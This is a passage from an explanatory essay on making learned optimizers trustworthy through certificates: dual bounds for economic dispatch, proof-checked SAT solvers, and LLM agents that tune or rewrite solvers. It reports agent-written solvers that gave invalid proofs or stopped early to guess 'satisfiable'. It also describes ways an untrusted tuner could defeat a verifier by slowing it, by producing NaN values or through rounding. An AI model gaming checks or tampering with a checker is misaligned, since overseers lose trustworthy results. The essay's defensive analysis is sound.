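Grid operators repeatedly work out how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost, a problem called economic dispatch. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts. One generator can supply up to 60 megawatts at $10 per megawatt-hour, and another up to 100 megawatts at $30. The cheapest plan takes 60 megawatts from the first and 40 from the second, and costs $1,800 an hour.

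The multiplier for the demand constraint is a price $\lambda$ for electricity. After completion, the bound is

$$100\lambda - 60\max(0,\lambda-10) - 100\max(0,\lambda-30).$$

The bound is what customers would pay at the predicted price, minus the largest profit the generators could make at that price. A predicted price of 25 gives a bound of $1,600, a price of 30 gives exactly $1,800, and a price of 40 gives $1,200. No price gives a bound above $1,800, so even a very inaccurate prediction gives a valid bound.

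*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) uses networks to predict both the plan and the multipliers. A smooth function keeps each generator's predicted output within its limits, and a further layer adjusts the outputs to match demand. Suppose the network in the small example proposes 50 and 40 megawatts, 10 short of demand. The generators have 10 and 60 megawatts to spare, so each uses a seventh of its spare capacity. The corrected plan of 51.4 and 48.6 megawatts costs about $1,971.

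With a predicted price of 25, the operator knows that this plan costs at most $371 more than the best one. The true excess is $171, but calculating it would require solving the problem. The operator can use the plan if an excess of up to $371 is acceptable and call a conventional solver otherwise. Even if an untrusted model's predictions are so poor that the operator has to call the solver every time, the bound never understates a plan's excess cost.

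The equations for alternating current are harder because they are not convex. According to *Optimization Learning* (2025), researchers first trained networks to predict multipliers for a convex relaxation of these equations, and the predictions were close to optimal. A relaxation loosens the constraints, which cannot raise the minimum cost, so its lower bounds also hold for the real grid. *PGLearn* (2025), a collection of training data and tools, includes the multipliers for this reason. But a plan that satisfies only the relaxed equations may be impossible on the real grid, so software has to check it against the original equations.

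### Satisfiability solvers that prove their answers

A satisfiability (SAT) solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a logical formula. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs and software. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its entries to be true. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of these clauses:

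$$(a \vee b), \quad (a \vee \neg b), \quad (\neg a \vee b), \quad (\neg a \vee \neg b).$$

The solver guesses values and works out their consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it learns a new clause that rules out the cause. Heuristics determine which variable it guesses next, when it restarts and which learned clauses it deletes. These heuristics can change the running time enormously, so they are good candidates for a learned tuner.

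If the solver finds an assignment, anyone can check it by substituting it into the formula. If it finds that none exists, it can write out the clauses it learned as a proof. Here the first line of the proof is the clause $a$. The checker assumes that $a$ is false. The first clause then forces $b$ to be true, which violates the second, so $a$ must be true. With $a$ true, the third clause forces $b$ to be true and the fourth fails, so the formula has no solution. The check doesn't depend on why the solver learned that clause, so the heuristics cannot affect whether the proof is valid.

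In the SAT Competition's main track, solvers must supply certificates for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers. SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists several formally verified checkers and also permits the answer "unknown". SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* adds separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which must follow the same rules as other solvers.

Not every claim of unsatisfiability comes with a proof. The organisers of the PB'26 competition (2026), which covers a related type of problem, warn on one results page that a claim of unsatisfiability "is not reliable". They check only that no other solver has found a solution.

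### Language models that tune or rewrite the solver

*DaSAThco* (2025) comes closest to a tuner in the usual sense. Its language model generates sets of heuristics in advance, and a learned selector chooses one for each new formula. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), Sun, Ye and colleagues have a language model write the heuristics for a modular solver. They report improvements of 40% over the original solver and 30% over the best existing solvers.

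Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, went further and let language-model agents rewrite entire solvers over 70 rounds. The agents received feedback only from the 2024 competition's problems. Their best solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same hardware.

Here the permitted set contains almost any program, and many of the programs were bad. Four versions gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, 11 crashed on some problems, and nine were much slower. In an earlier trial of 20 rounds without the researchers' written rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Some of the agents' changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable, but such a guess cannot pass the check without a valid assignment.

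Yu and colleagues tested each version on problems with known answers, and no version that passed later gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. Those tests are good evidence that a version will answer new formulas correctly, but the guarantee comes from checking every answer it gives in use.

That check takes time. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the research group SAtRes, describes a parallel solver that won its track in the 2026 competition and a significantly weaker variant that checks proofs while it runs. The variant used a different underlying solver, so checking may explain only part of the difference.

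### What a bad tuner can still do

A tuner can make the bounds useless. Suppose a network adds together 100 copies of the first tiny network, each with its own input. The true minimum of the sum is zero, but the worst permitted slopes give a lower bound of −100, which is too loose to prove that the sum stays above −10.

A bad setting can also prevent a component from returning an answer. A satisfiability solver with bad heuristics may run until its time limit, and a verifier may keep splitting the problem. Software that uses the result must therefore treat a missing proof as a failure. If a robot may move unless the verifier rejects the motion, a tuner can allow an unsafe motion just by slowing the verifier.

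The tuner can still influence which valid answer the user gets. A formula that describes acceptable delivery schedules may have thousands of solutions, including some the user would dislike. The check enforces only the requirements the user wrote down.

As with the quadratic-program solver, the software can run a second copy with default settings. It then keeps the higher of the two bounds, so the tuner cannot make the result worse than the default.

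### What still has to be trusted

The clip is a single line of code, but it can fail if a slope is "not a number", the special value computers use for the result of an undefined calculation. Any less-than or greater-than comparison with this value is false, so a clip that replaces slopes below 0 or above 1 leaves it unchanged. The bound then also becomes "not a number", and a verifier that reports failure only when the bound is below zero would report a proof. The clip has to reject this value explicitly.

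Rounding can also turn a valid bound into a false one. Rounding a value near 1,000 to a 32-bit floating-point number can change it by roughly 0.00003. In a calculation that involves such values, a reported minimum of 0.00001 does not prove that the true minimum is positive. According to the tool descriptions collected by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, while PyRAT accounts for rounding.

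The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result, as many as 15 correct results earn. But when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violated property must supply a valid counterexample for the organisers to accept its claim. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

The tuner can search with fast, inexact arithmetic and pass on only its final slopes, because every permitted slope gives a valid bound. Trusted software then recalculates the intervals and the bound once, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so this careful arithmetic need not slow down the tuning. The same method works for predicted multipliers.

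Satisfiability proofs involve no rounding, and a verified checker removes most doubt about the checking program. But the checker must read the original formula, not a copy that the solver could have changed. When a language model writes the solver, the solver should run without permission to modify the formula or the checker.
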